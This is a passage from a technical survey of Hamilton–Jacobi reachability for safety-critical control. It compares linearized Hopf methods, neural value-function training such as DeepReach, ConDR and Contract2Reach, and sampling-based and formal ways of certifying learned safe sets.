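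Each moving plane satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi equation exactly and starts at or below g, so by the comparison principle it stays at or below the true value. So does the maximum of any collection of planes. Apart from rounding and integration errors, stopping the search early can therefore only underestimate the value. This makes the answer more cautious in an avoidance problem, but when the aim is to reach a goal, it can wrongly include states that cannot reach it.

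Even with a complete search, the formula may give a value below the true one when neither the control nor the disturbance clearly dominates, so that H is neither convex nor concave in p. Sharpless and colleagues explain this and show that the formula is still sound for avoidance in such cases.

But the formula describes only one final moment, and combining its results for many moments can miss unsafe states, as in the example of the train and the broken track.

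### Giving the linearization error to the opponent

Most vehicles are nonlinear. Sharpless and colleagues write the true dynamics as a linear model ℓ plus an error ε:

dx/dt = ℓ(x, u, d) + ε, with ‖ε‖ ≤ δ\*

The opponent then chooses ε at every moment. For avoidance, this lowers the linear model's Hamiltonian by δ\*‖p‖, and the Hopf formula still applies. The result is sound for the same reason as with dropped variables: the real motion is one of the opponent's options. The unknown is much smaller here than with dropped variables.

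The method has three steps:

1. Enclose every path that could end in the target, whatever the control and disturbance do. Zonotope or Taylor-model methods can do this quickly, working backwards from the target.
2. Choose a linear model and find an upper limit δ\* on its error over that whole region and all permitted inputs.
3. Solve the linear game with the stronger opponent.

Sharpless and colleagues prove that the resulting value never overestimates the true value in avoidance problems and never underestimates it in goal-reaching problems. The proof relies on the region in step 1. The error might be unbounded over all states, but only the error inside the region matters, because a path that leaves the region can't end in the target.

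The guarantee holds only if δ\* is a true upper bound on the error. An engineer can obtain one from bounds on the second derivatives of the dynamics or from interval arithmetic, but the largest error in a sample of states is only an estimate. *Computing Forward Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Adaptive Multirotor Controllers* (2022) assumes that the linearization error is "either bounded or neglected". If the error is neglected, the computed set is sound for the linear model but not for the aircraft.

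On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system, the method gave sets that were conservative relative to the grid solution, but much less so than the region from step 1, which does not account for the opposing aims of control and disturbance. Sharpless and colleagues also applied the method to a pursuit game among five Dubins cars, with 15 state variables.

The error limit can grow quickly with the size of the region. Replacing sin x with x causes an error of at most 0.021 for x between −0.5 and 0.5, but up to 0.16 for x between −1 and 1. A longer horizon usually needs a larger region, and the error limit eventually becomes too large for the answer to be useful.

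### Adding variables to make the system more linear

Adding variables can make a nonlinear system linear. For example, the system dx/dt = ax, dy/dt = b(y − x²), where a and b are constants, becomes exactly linear if we add the variable z = x², because then dy/dt = b(y − z) and dz/dt = 2az. But if a control u is added to dx/dt, the equation for z gains the nonlinear term 2xu.

In a companion paper, *State-Augmented Linear Games with Antagonistic Error for High-Dimensional, Nonlinear Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Sharpless, Chow and Herbert (2024) let the opponent control the error left by such terms. They prove that the result is conservative if the error bound holds throughout a suitable region of the enlarged space. Earlier work had combined added variables with the Hopf formula, but without this guarantee.

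Koopman theory is the systematic way to find useful variables. It describes nonlinear motion through functions of the state that evolve linearly. A Koopman eigenfunction grows or shrinks at a constant rate λ along every path without inputs. With n suitable eigenfunctions as coordinates, the motion of an n-variable system without inputs becomes linear near an equilibrium, and no extra variables are needed. The effects of the control and the disturbance still depend on the state.

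Sutavani and Vaidya (2026), in *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary*, handle that dependence in two ways, only the first of which gives a guarantee. It places constant upper and lower limits on the strength of each input. The true reachable set then lies between the result for the strongest control and weakest disturbance and the result for the reverse. The proof requires exact eigenfunctions and limits that hold at every state in the region where the system moves. Computing the sets also requires the search over p to find the true maximum. Their two-variable example has known eigenfunctions and a formula that gives the limits, but these limits are wide, allowing the strength of each input to vary by a factor of three.

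The second way replaces each input's effect with its average over sampled states, which gives an estimate. Sutavani and Vaidya use it for robot arms with four and six state variables, and also learn the eigenfunctions from simulated motion. For the four-variable arm, the plotted set was larger than a grid solver's. Because the task was to reach a goal, overestimating the set is the dangerous error, although some of the difference may come from the grid. The six-variable arm had no reference solution because the grid did not fit in memory.

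### When an enclosure is too loose

Simulation is a quick way to check whether an enclosure is too large. If hundreds of simulated paths from all parts of the initial set stay close together while the enclosure spreads far around them, it is probably much too large. In a stable system with a constant disturbance limit, an enclosure that keeps widening suggests wrapping. In a nonlinear analysis, the engineer should also watch the limit on the linearization error. A larger set produces a larger error limit, which enlarges the next set, and the enclosure can grow out of control within a few steps. In a Hopf calculation, a δ\* as large as the push the control can exert is a warning sign.

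Shorter steps reduce the margin added to cover the time between steps, but they can make the computation much longer. On a model of a vibrating beam with 2,000 variables, JuliaReach took 3.7 seconds with steps of 0.9 microseconds when the load was uncertain but constant, and 869 seconds with steps of a nanosecond when the load could vary at any moment. CORA, which set its parameters automatically, took 37 and 68 seconds respectively.

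If wrapping causes the looseness, shorter steps may not help, as the turning square shows. Bogomolov and colleagues at first failed to prove two of their limits in discrete time, and succeeded only after lengthening the step, though a longer step also means checking fewer moments.

Richer shapes reduce wrapping directly. In a competition problem about three vehicles driving in a line, Althoff and colleagues report that JuliaReach proved the looser of two distance limits in 22 seconds, using a zonotope order of 58. For the tighter limit, it used an order of 116 with the same step size and took 180 seconds. CORA raised its order from 400 to 800 and more than halved its step size, which increased its time from 8 to 25 seconds.

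Splitting the initial set helps most with nonlinear systems, where halving the width of a piece cuts the usual linearization error to about a quarter. If the system is linear and the shape represents its reachable set exactly, splitting gains nothing, because the pieces together reach the same states as the whole. Halving the range of each of n variables creates 2ⁿ pieces, or 1,024 for ten variables, so it is better to split only the variables that contribute most to the error. The pieces can be analyzed in parallel, but the original set is verified safe only if every piece passes.

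## Learning the value function with a neural network

Enclosures work best when the controller is fixed or the dynamics are nearly linear. A neural network can approximate the value function of the full game between control and disturbance, with nonlinear dynamics and without a grid. However, ordinary training doesn't prevent errors that make unsafe states look safe.

### How DeepReach works

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, trained a network that takes a state x and the time left τ and returns an estimate V_θ(τ, x) of the value, where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Nobody has a supply of correct values for high-dimensional systems, so the training uses the equation itself:

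1. Draw about 65,000 random states, with times.
2. Compute V_θ at each one, together with its derivatives in time and in every state variable.
3. Put the derivatives into the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality and take the absolute value of max{∂V_θ/∂τ − H(x, ∇V_θ), V_θ − g}, which is zero for the true value function.
4. For points with τ = 0, also take the absolute difference between V_θ and g.
5. Adjust θ to reduce a weighted total of these errors, called the loss, and start again with new points.

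Step 4 is needed because any constant below every value of g also makes the error in step 3 zero. Training begins with τ = 0 alone and then gradually lengthens the horizon, so that correct values can spread outwards from the target set. The network uses sine functions. The more common ReLU networks consist of flat pieces whose slopes jump at the joins, and their errors on Air3D were about ten times as large.

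The paper's two biggest examples were large for 2020. One has nine state variables and three vehicles, a pursuer and two evaders. Engineers usually approximated such problems by computing a tube for each pair of vehicles and taking the union. The union misses states from which the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide, because the turn that saves an evader from one vehicle may send it into the other. This is the same error as a leaking corner. The nine-variable network found such states. The other example has ten variables and two cars that must pass a stranded vehicle from opposite directions. Training took 20 and 25 hours on one graphics processor. Newer methods handle more variables, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports benchmarks with up to 80.

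DeepReach's network has fewer than a million weights. An extra state variable adds 512 weights, one for each unit in the first layer, whereas it makes a grid with 100 points per dimension 100 times larger. The computation required depends mainly on how complicated the value function is. Bansal and Tomlin solved the two-aircraft game in three relative coordinates and in six absolute ones. Training took 16 and 17 hours respectively, with almost the same accuracy, because the value depends only on the relative position and heading in both cases. A function with fine detail in all six dimensions would need a larger network and many more samples. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect their method to avoid the curse of dimensionality in general, and they acknowledge that prediction errors make it difficult to guarantee safety.

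### Why a small loss permits dangerous errors

DeepReach's loss penalizes positive and negative residuals equally. In the airway example, the unsafe candidate r − 5 − 0.5τ and the safe candidate r − 5 − 1.5τ have residuals of equal size and opposite sign, so their losses are equal over almost the whole ten-minute horizon.

Averaging over sampled points can hide an even larger error. In the example of two tanks that share one pump, the wrong candidate W = min(x, y) breaks the inequality only on the line x = y, where random samples almost never land. Everywhere else DeepReach's loss is zero, because W equals g. A smooth network can only approximate the crease on that line by bending sharply within a thin strip, and the thinner the strip, the less it adds to the average loss.

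Training does produce such false solutions. Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, studied a pursuit game on a circle and on its two- and four-dimensional counterparts, where a formula gives the exact time to capture. A false solution can arise if the network treats some point with no pursuer as another place where the evader can be caught. The equation then holds everywhere except at that point. One standard type of network ended in false solutions in all 30 runs, with small residuals but wrong values over most of the space. In this game, such solutions predict capture too early, which is harmless for the evader but dangerous for a pursuer who relies on the prediction. In the tank example, the error is dangerous because the value is too high.

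Giving the network the distance between the players as an input fixed the problem in all 30 runs. Jimenez and colleagues also devised a test that needs no exact solution. It compares the value at a point with the values on either side, because the true solution of this game can have ridges but not valleys. The test requires a convex Hamiltonian, but when control and disturbance both matter, the Hamiltonian is often neither convex nor concave, in which case no such rule exists.

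### Exact boundary conditions and simulated games

A simple change removes step 4 altogether. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, write the value as

V_θ(τ, x) = g(x) + τ · N_θ(τ, x)

where N_θ is the network's output. At τ = 0 this equals g whatever the weights are, so there is no second error to balance against the first. To compare networks, they lowered each one's claims by a statistical estimate of its error and measured how much of the state space it could still call safe. For a rocket landing, the share rose from 0.4 percent with DeepReach to 33.4 percent. For a robot among cluttered obstacles it rose from 41 to 61 percent.

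Simulated games can also provide approximate values to train on. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens et al., 2025) starts from a random state and tries many random control sequences against an opponent that picks the disturbance using the gradient of the current network. It keeps the best sequence, searches again around it, and labels the starting state with the lowest value of g along the resulting path. It also runs a separate set of games with the roles swapped. A label is too low if the search misses the best control, and too high if the network-guided opponent picks poor disturbances.

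Givens and colleagues later trained DeepReach and MADR under matched conditions, both with the exact boundary condition. On Air3D, MADR's tube had a 95.2 percent overlap with the true one, compared with 93.9 percent for DeepReach's. But MADR misclassified 2.7 percent of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.2 percent for DeepReach. According to Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, an earlier version of MADR for systems without an opponent addresses this kind of error by ending training with a phase that gives extra weight to states the network wrongly classifies as safe.

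### What the convergence theorem leaves open

Hofgard (2024) proved in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that if DeepReach's loss tends to zero over a sequence of networks, the networks converge uniformly to the true value function. The loss in this theorem uses the largest error at any state, not the average. This rules out the false tank solution, because a smooth network that imitates the crease has a residual of about +0.5 somewhere in the strip, however thin the strip is.

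The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't bound the error of a finished network with a loss of 0.01. It also assumes that the true value function is smooth, but real value functions usually have creases. Even in the two-aircraft example, g has a kink where the aircraft coincide. A program can estimate the largest error only from samples. Even so, about five minutes of training on that estimate visibly improved a network that had already trained for 16 hours, especially where the aircraft face each other.

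In *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods*, Nakano (2026) uses squared residuals at sampled points to derive error bounds for a related class of equations. The bounds hold with high probability, but they require smoothness and a limit on the size of the network's derivatives, because otherwise the network could bend sharply between samples.

### ConDR trains for errors on the safe side

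The comparison principle suggests a different aim for training. A network that is a subsolution everywhere never calls an unsafe state safe, even if it is inaccurate. Givens and colleagues designed ConDR to train towards one. It first changes the form of the output:

V_θ(τ, x) = g(x) − τ · softplus(N_θ(τ, x))

Softplus is a smooth function that is always positive, so the condition V_θ ≤ g holds exactly, whatever the weights are. The other condition requires the residual r = ∂V_θ/∂τ − H(x, ∇V_θ) to be at most zero, and no formula for the output ensures that. ConDR aims for a residual of −ε, where ε is a chosen safety margin, and its loss is a weighted sum of three averages over the sampled points:

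- max(0, r + ε), which penalizes only residuals above −ε. A network that misses this target by less than ε still satisfies r ≤ 0.
- min(|r + ε|, g − V_θ), which is small only if the residual is close to −ε or the value is close to g. It prevents the network from calling everything unsafe.
- max(0, −(r + ε)), with a small weight, which discourages residuals far below the target and makes training more accurate.

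Tests on Air3D show why the extra terms matter. With only the one-sided penalty, the network classified every state as unsafe, so the safety filter was always in control. Aircraft using this filter collided in 35 percent of simulated pursuits, compared with 18 percent with no filter, presumably because the gradient of such a value function gives poor steering. Adding the second term reduced collisions to 2 percent, and with the full method there were none.

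ConDR's main theorem concerns V_ε, the exact solution of the equation with the margin built in:

V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V

V_ε is a subsolution, so it cannot exceed the true value V. It is also at most ετ below V, because V − ετ satisfies the same shifted conditions and V_ε is the largest function that does. In the airway example with ε = 0.5, V_ε is the candidate r − 5 − 1.5τ. This is exactly 0.5τ below V, so the bound can't be improved in general.

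This theorem covers the ideal solution that training aims for, which a trained network only approximates. ConDR's networks still violated a subsolution condition at 1 to 3 percent of 200,000 random points, depending on the system, compared with 25 to 52 percent for DeepReach and MADR.

| | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air6D: unsafe states called safe | 0.0123 | 0.0196 | 0.0006 |
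| Air6D: safe states called unsafe | 0.0032 | 0.0040 | 0.0065 |
| Air6D: states where the value is not above the true one | 47% | 53% | 99% |
| Nine variables: collision rate (0.155 with no filter) | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.042 |
| Thirteen variables: collision rate (0.085 with no filter) | 0.081 | 0.079 | 0.052 |
| Thirteen variables: sampled points that break a condition | 49% | 48% | 3% |

Air6D is the two-aircraft game in absolute coordinates, so its true tube is known from the three-variable version. The nine-variable system has three cooperating vehicles, and the thirteen-variable one is a quadrotor avoiding a cylinder. Neither has a disturbance, and because their true solutions are unknown, some starting states in those tests may have been impossible to keep safe. On the quadrotor, ConDR took over from the ordinary controller on 1.4 percent of time steps, and DeepReach did on 0.6 percent.

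Even on Air6D, classifying states correctly was not enough to prevent collisions. Aircraft using ConDR still collided in 7.8 percent of runs against an opponent trained for the game, compared with 9.8 percent for DeepReach, even when they started only from states known to be safe. The filter steers by the gradient of the value function, and a network can get the boundary nearly right but have an inaccurate gradient near it.

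Givens and colleagues tested whether an engineer could get the same protection by training DeepReach as usual and then moving its boundary outwards. They treated every state with V_θ ≤ c as unsafe and raised c until each method missed at most 1 percent of the unsafe states. ConDR's tube was then 2 percent smaller than DeepReach's on Air3D and practically the same size on Air6D. ConDR's advantage was clearer in flight. To eliminate collisions on Air3D, the other methods had to intervene 60 to 80 percent more often than ConDR did without any shift.

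A shift of δT, where T is the horizon length, would give a real guarantee if engineers could show that the residual never exceeds δ. Givens and colleagues estimated δ by sorting the violations at their 200,000 points and taking one just beyond the 99th percentile. With 99.9 percent confidence, the violation exceeds this estimate in at most 1 percent of the sampled region. For the quadrotor, δ is 0.158, nearly twice the training margin of 0.085.

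The remaining 1 percent could include a thin strip like the one in the tank example. One-sided training doesn't remove this risk, because the first two terms of ConDR's loss are also zero for the false tank solution away from its crease. In the quadrotor problem, 200,000 points are equivalent to a grid with 2.4 points per dimension, if time is counted as a dimension. Proving a bound at every state requires certification after training.

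In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) also train towards a subsolution, but actively search for states that violate the inequality. Their network handles many arrangements of obstacles without retraining. They cap the value of g at a fixed distance from an obstacle, so obstacles beyond a known range can't affect the answer and the network needs only a small window around the robot as input.

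### Contract2Reach replaces derivatives with finite steps

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, avoid the pointwise residual. They divide the horizon into slices of length Δt and train a separate network for each slice, starting from τ = 0. Each new slice has to satisfy

V_new(x) = min{ g(x), (1 − β) V_old(x) + β · max over u of V_new(x + f(x, u)Δs) }

β = Δt / (Δt + Δs)

V_old is the finished slice with Δt less time remaining, and Δs is the length of a short trial step. Applying the right-hand side to any two candidates multiplies the largest difference between them by at most β. If Δt and Δs are equal, β is one half, and ten rounds reduce the difference at least a thousandfold. Repeated application therefore converges to a single solution.

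The finite step also makes it possible to detect the false tank solution. From a state near the line x = y, at least one tank falls below the present minimum after a step Δs, whatever the pump setting. The rule therefore lowers the value throughout the band where the two levels differ by less than Δs, which is wide enough for random samples to land in.

Lee and colleagues prove that the exact scheme converges to the true value function as both steps shrink to zero. The theorem doesn't give the sign of the error at a nonzero step size, and it doesn't cover errors in the trained networks. A standard bound limits the effect of those network errors on each slice, but only if the largest error over all states is known. As a practical safeguard, the method computes a second estimate by simulating the system under the network's own control, and trains on the lower of the two. If the finished slices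 are accurate, the simulated value can't exceed the true value, because no controller can do better than the best one.

The tests measured the share of states called safe from which the network's own controller then failed:

| Test system | DeepReach | DeepReach with simulated labels | Contract2Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 81.4% | 1.41% | 0.06% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 3.71% | 0.14% | 0.24% |
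| Publisher–subscriber system, 40 variables | 6.60% | 0.25% | 3.04% |

On the drone, DeepReach classified almost every state as safe. On the 40-variable system, the network with simulated labels has the lowest failure rate. However, its boundary had the wrong number of curves in 72 percent of the two-dimensional slices examined, compared with 27 percent for Contract2Reach. These slices occupy almost none of the 40-dimensional space, so errors in them hardly affect the overall rate. The method as published includes no disturbance, and its failure rates measure something different from ConDR's, so the two sets of results can't be ranked.

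### HJ-Gauss allows an undetermined answer

Molu and colleagues don't train a network. HJ-Gauss adds a smoothing term of strength δ to the equation and then changes variables. If the Hamiltonian is a simple quadratic, this turns the problem into the equation for spreading heat, whose solution is an average over random points y drawn from a bell curve around x:

V ≈ −(1/c) · log( average of exp(−c · g(y)) )

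For other Hamiltonians, c depends on the unknown gradient of V. The method guesses c, computes V, updates c from the result and repeats.

The total error E has four parts. More rounds reduce the first, more samples reduce the second, and less smoothing reduces the third, although it also makes the average harder to estimate. The fourth comes from treating c as fixed within each round, and no amount of computation removes it. Molu and colleagues saw its effect in their three-variable tests, where the average of 30 runs still didn't match the grid solution.

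Their certificate accounts for all four. It labels a state safe if the estimate is above E, unsafe if it is below −E, and undetermined otherwise. With a stated probability, every "safe" and "unsafe" label is correct. The certificate is useful only if E is small. In the three-variable games, the largest differences from the grid were between 0.7 and 1.35, while capture occurs at a distance of 1.5, so the undetermined band could be nearly as wide as the capture region or wider. The 45-variable game has no reference solution. The figures reported for it, 0.0002 to 0.0006, measure how much the answer changed in the last round, and Molu and colleagues describe the result as showing "*scalability*, not certified accuracy".

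| | ConDR | Contract2Reach | HJ-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the value | One network trained on a one-sided residual | A network for each time slice, trained on finite steps and simulations | Random samples around each state |
| Largest system in the tests above | 13 variables | 40 variables | 45 variables |
| Guarantee | The ideal solution is conservative and errs by at most ετ | The exact scheme approaches the true value as its steps shrink | Verdicts outside the undetermined band are correct with a stated probability |
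| Needed to certify an actual result | A residual bound at every state | A bound on the total error at every state | A numerical bound on the total error E |

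## Checking a learned value function by sampling or by proof

A small average training loss doesn't limit a trained network's error at any particular state. An engineer can check the network after training in two ways. One is to simulate the system from many random states and count the failures. This gives an upper bound, at a stated confidence, on the share of states in the supposedly safe set from which the system fails. The other is to have a solver prove that an inequality holds at every state in a region. Sampling has worked for nine state variables and networks of ordinary size, while proofs that cover a whole region have so far involved at most six variables and very small networks.

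### Raising the threshold until the failures stop

A learned value function also provides a controller, so an engineer can check the values by running the controller. If a state has a positive value but the controller fails from there, either the value is wrong or the controller is too weak, and the state can't be counted as safe. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use this test to correct the learned safe set. They define δ as the highest learned value among all states from which the learned controller fails. Every state with a value above δ is then safe, because the learned controller avoids failure from there and the best controller can do no worse.

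Finding δ exactly would mean checking every state, so they estimate it by *scenario optimization*, which replaces a condition on all states with the same condition on a random sample:

1. Draw N random states from those whose learned value is above the current threshold. In the first round, draw from all states.
2. Simulate the system from each one under the learned controller.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failures and return to step 1.
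4. If no run fails, stop and keep the states above the threshold.

The tests used 75,683 states per round, and the method usually stopped after three or four rounds. In the first test, a Dubins car had to avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres. Lin and Bansal deliberately stopped training the network after 8,000 iterations instead of 100,000, and the learned tube left out some unsafe states. The method raised the threshold to 0.37, and the enlarged tube then contained the true tube in every plotted slice. In a separate check of a million states from the recovered safe set, three runs failed.

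Most of the errors occurred near one heading, but a single threshold enlarges the tube at every heading. A second network sorted the states into ten groups by predicted error, and giving each group its own threshold enlarged the recovered safe set by 35 percent. For a fully trained network the threshold was −0.0016, so the correction slightly shrank the tube. On a nine-variable problem with three cars, the correction removed 26 percent of the learned safe set.

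### How many simulations a claim needs

If the controller fails from a share p of the recovered set, N independent samples all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To rule out a share above ε with confidence 1 − β, an engineer therefore needs

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β

If no sample fails, 688 samples are enough to show with 99.9 percent confidence that the failure share is at most 1 percent, because N must be at least ln 0.001 / ln 0.99 = 687.3. Showing that the share is at most one in a million takes about 6.9 million samples at the same confidence. Sampling scales so well because the formula doesn't depend on the number of state variables. Increasing the confidence by reducing β from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹⁶ takes only 5.3 times as many samples. The formula in the 2022 paper is looser and requires 1,582 samples where 688 are enough.

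That method can't accept a set in which any sampled run fails, so a few bad states can force the threshold far up. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow k failures among the N samples if

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. Allowing one failure raises the number of samples required from 688 to 920. On the three-car problem, the failure-free method found a set covering 56 percent of the state space, at least 99.999 percent of which is safe. Tolerating some failures increased the coverage to 81 percent but lowered the minimum safe share to 99.974 percent, which makes the share allowed to be unsafe 26 times as large.

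*Conformal prediction*, a common way to attach error rates to machine-learning predictions, leads to the same formula. Here, it scores each state in a held-out sample by how close its simulated run came to failure. A new state drawn in the same way is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so if k of the N samples fail, the new state is safe with an average probability of at least (N − k)/(N + 1). Lin and Bansal prove that the standard "split" version of conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimization, so using both adds no assurance.

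They also retrain the network on the simulated outcomes, giving errors on the cautious side a thousandth of the usual weight. They then look for the largest set in which at most one in 10,000 states leads to failure, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶.

| Test system | Safe share of the state space before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars, nine variables | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing, six variables | 33.4% | 36.6% |
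| Rocket landing with no-go zones, six variables | 0% | 19% |

An engineer who tries several thresholds on the same data and keeps the best one has to account for the added chance of a lucky sample. With 20 thresholds at 99.9 percent confidence each, the chance that at least one bound is false can reach 2 percent.

### What a small failure share can hide

Shrinking every side of a nine-dimensional box to 22 percent of its length leaves about one millionth of the volume. A failure share of one in a million could therefore be a single unsafe region spanning more than a fifth of every variable's range. If the three cars normally drive within that region, they could fail on every trip without contradicting the guarantee.

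The probability refers to the distribution the samples came from, and Lin and Bansal sample uniformly from the recovered set. Real vehicles don't visit states uniformly. A safety filter makes the mismatch worse because it takes over only when the value gets close to the threshold, so it handles states near the boundary, where a small error in the value is enough to misclassify them. An engineer can instead sample from states recorded in operation and apply the same formula. But a new route or main controller changes the distribution, and the old samples no longer support the claim.

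Disturbances also make states harder to check by simulation. Lin and Bansal's test systems have none, so one simulation is enough to check each state. With a disturbance, a successful run shows that a state is safe only if the simulation used the worst disturbance, which is usually unknown. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) assumes a limit on how far any permitted disturbance can push a vehicle off its undisturbed path. If the limit is half a metre, an undisturbed path that stays more than half a metre from every obstacle is safe under every permitted disturbance. The result for each sampled state then covers all these disturbances, provided the assumed limit is correct.

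The claim about states outside the sample is still probabilistic, although the paper calls them "certified". *From Global to Local* (2026) also describes its lower bound on the value as probabilistically certified. This means that, with a stated confidence, the bound marks an unsafe state as safe with at most a stated probability under the sampling distribution. Readers should therefore check whether a "certified" result comes with a probability.

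### Searching for any point that breaks the bound

The first proof method works directly on the residual. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables make a formula true. They give it two questions:

- With no time left, does V_θ differ from g by more than ε₁ at any state in the region?
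- At any state and time in the region, is the size of the residual greater than ε₂?

If the solver finds such a point, training resumes with a tenth of the new samples drawn near it, and then the solver tries again. Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. If no such point exists, both bounds hold everywhere in the region, and

|V_θ − V| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

where T − t is the time left, written τ in earlier sections. The bound follows from the comparison principle. To avoid an unsafe set, the engineer treats every state with V_θ ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) as unsafe.

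This kind of search would also expose the false solution for the two tanks, because the solver has to rule out every part of the region. But it checks nothing outside the region, so the bound is reliable only for states from which the system can't leave the region within the horizon.

No algorithm can decide every formula that contains functions such as sines, so CARe's solver, dReal, works with a small numerical tolerance. It divides the region into boxes and calculates a guaranteed range for the residual over each one. If the bound is 0.27 and the tolerance is 0.001, the solver may report a point where the residual is only 0.2695, a false alarm that causes some unnecessary training. But it reports "no counterexample" only after excluding every point that exceeds the bound, including those that exceed it by less than the tolerance, so that result also holds for the exact problem.

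The published test used the double integrator, the cart with a position and a velocity, over a horizon of one second. The network had one hidden layer of 16 neurons, whereas Lin and Bansal's networks had three layers of 512. Solanki and colleagues first proved a total error bound of ε = 0.30 in 23 minutes. When they tightened the bound to 0.27, the solver found a counterexample in 22 seconds. After three minutes of retraining, the proof succeeded in 46 minutes. The same network also passed at 0.243, in 92 minutes. At 0.2187 the solver found another counterexample, and further training couldn't remove the error.

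Even the best of these bounds is loose. By the paper's formula, g reaches its minimum of −0.5 at the centre of the initial set, so an error of 0.243 is almost half the magnitude of that minimum. According to the paper, the solver limits the network's size in practice.

A designer concerned only with avoidance can let the solver ignore residuals that err on the safe side, and training with ConDR already puts most residuals on that side. Gim and colleagues prove one-sided bounds of this kind for systems with random motion. For problems without an opponent, Liu's *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) also derives relative error bounds from a verified residual and bounds how far the resulting controller falls short of the best one.

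### Proving that the system stays in the safe set

A safety proof doesn't have to show that the learned value is accurate. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, fix a controller and prove two properties of the learned safe set:

- Every state in the set satisfies the safety constraint.
- From every state in the set, the controller's next step leads to another state in the set.

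Together they imply that the system stays safe forever, however poorly the network approximates the true value function. Yang and colleagues use ReLU networks, whose outputs consist of flat pieces, so the search for a counterexample becomes a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, the whole-number variables record whether each neuron is on or off. Because each failed proof gives only one counterexample, the method first looks for large batches of them with a faster, incomplete search. It runs the full proof only when that search finds almost none.

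The method succeeded on nine control problems with two to six state variables, using value networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The final proof took between half a second and about five minutes. The number of flat pieces affected the time more than the number of state variables did. A six-variable robot arm with linear dynamics took 5.5 seconds, while a four-variable cart balancing a pole took 172 seconds. Yang and colleagues therefore penalize extra pieces during training. Without that penalty, a four-variable quadrotor problem exceeded a two-hour limit, and with it the final proof took 2.9 seconds.

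Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the safe set, and an empty set satisfies both properties trivially. This happened on the robot arm until Yang and colleagues added a term that rewards including states from which the next step enters the set. The certificate then covered 40 percent of the states from which the controller was actually safe, compared with about 95 percent on the two-variable problems.

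*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same kind of proof but improves the search for counterexamples. It uses decision trees to map whole regions of failure, then trains on samples from these regions. On the robot arm, the certified share rose from 49 to 70 percent and the average total time fell from 133 minutes to 29. A comparison run that searched by uniform random sampling never reached a proof on this problem. Coverage did not improve on the cart-pole problem, because the mapped regions are boxes and fit its curved boundary poorly. The largest value network tested had two layers of 64 neurons and was used only on the two-variable pendulum.

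Clement and colleagues also used a certificate as a safety filter on a small racing car. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the ordinary controller crashed every time, the backup controller crashed four times, and the filtered system never crashed. Five runs without a crash show only that the failure rate is below 45 percent, with 95 percent confidence, so the case for the filter depends on the proof and its assumptions. The proof covers one fixed backup controller and assumes no disturbance. It also replaces the car's dynamics under that controller with a neural network model, and the safety theorem assumes that this model is exact throughout the certified set. Yang and colleagues make the same kind of substitution for nonlinear systems.

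### Certifying only the states nearby

A proof can cover more state variables if it concerns a small region. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, certify a ball of states around a chosen one. Their method relies on *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. It has three steps:

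1. Simulate the system from the centre of the ball with the learned controller and no disturbance, and record the controls.
2. Calculate how far any other path could stray from this one if it starts in the ball, uses the same controls and meets any permitted disturbance.
3. Check that the simulated path reaches the goal and satisfies every constraint with enough room to spare for that distance.

If the check passes, every state in the ball can reach the goal safely under every permitted disturbance. The proof does not use the learned value function, and the controller network can be any size because the method only runs it along one path. Li and colleagues applied the method to a 12-variable race between two drones and a 10-variable highway problem, at about ten checks per second. In simulations with random disturbances, the learned controller succeeded in 89 percent of drone runs that started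 in the learned set. It succeeded in every run that started in the set certified by a tighter version of the method, which solves a series of optimization problems in steps 2 and 3.

The distance in step 2 can grow exponentially with the horizon. If the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is 1.1 per step, an initial difference may grow 4.2-fold in 15 steps and 17-fold in 30, and at long enough horizons the check rejects states that are safe. Covering a whole state space also brings back the curse of dimensionality. If the radius of each ball is a tenth of each variable's range, a regular grid in 12 dimensions needs 18¹², or about 10¹⁵, balls. The method is therefore most useful during operation, when only the ball around the current state has to be checked.

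An engineer could also use a Lipschitz constant of the network to bound how much the residual can change between sampled points. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) proves that computing the exact constant over the whole input space is intractable even for very simple convex networks, although approximating it to a fixed accuracy is feasible in low dimensions. An upper bound on the constant is enough for a sound proof, but if the bound is far above the true constant, the samples have to be much closer together.

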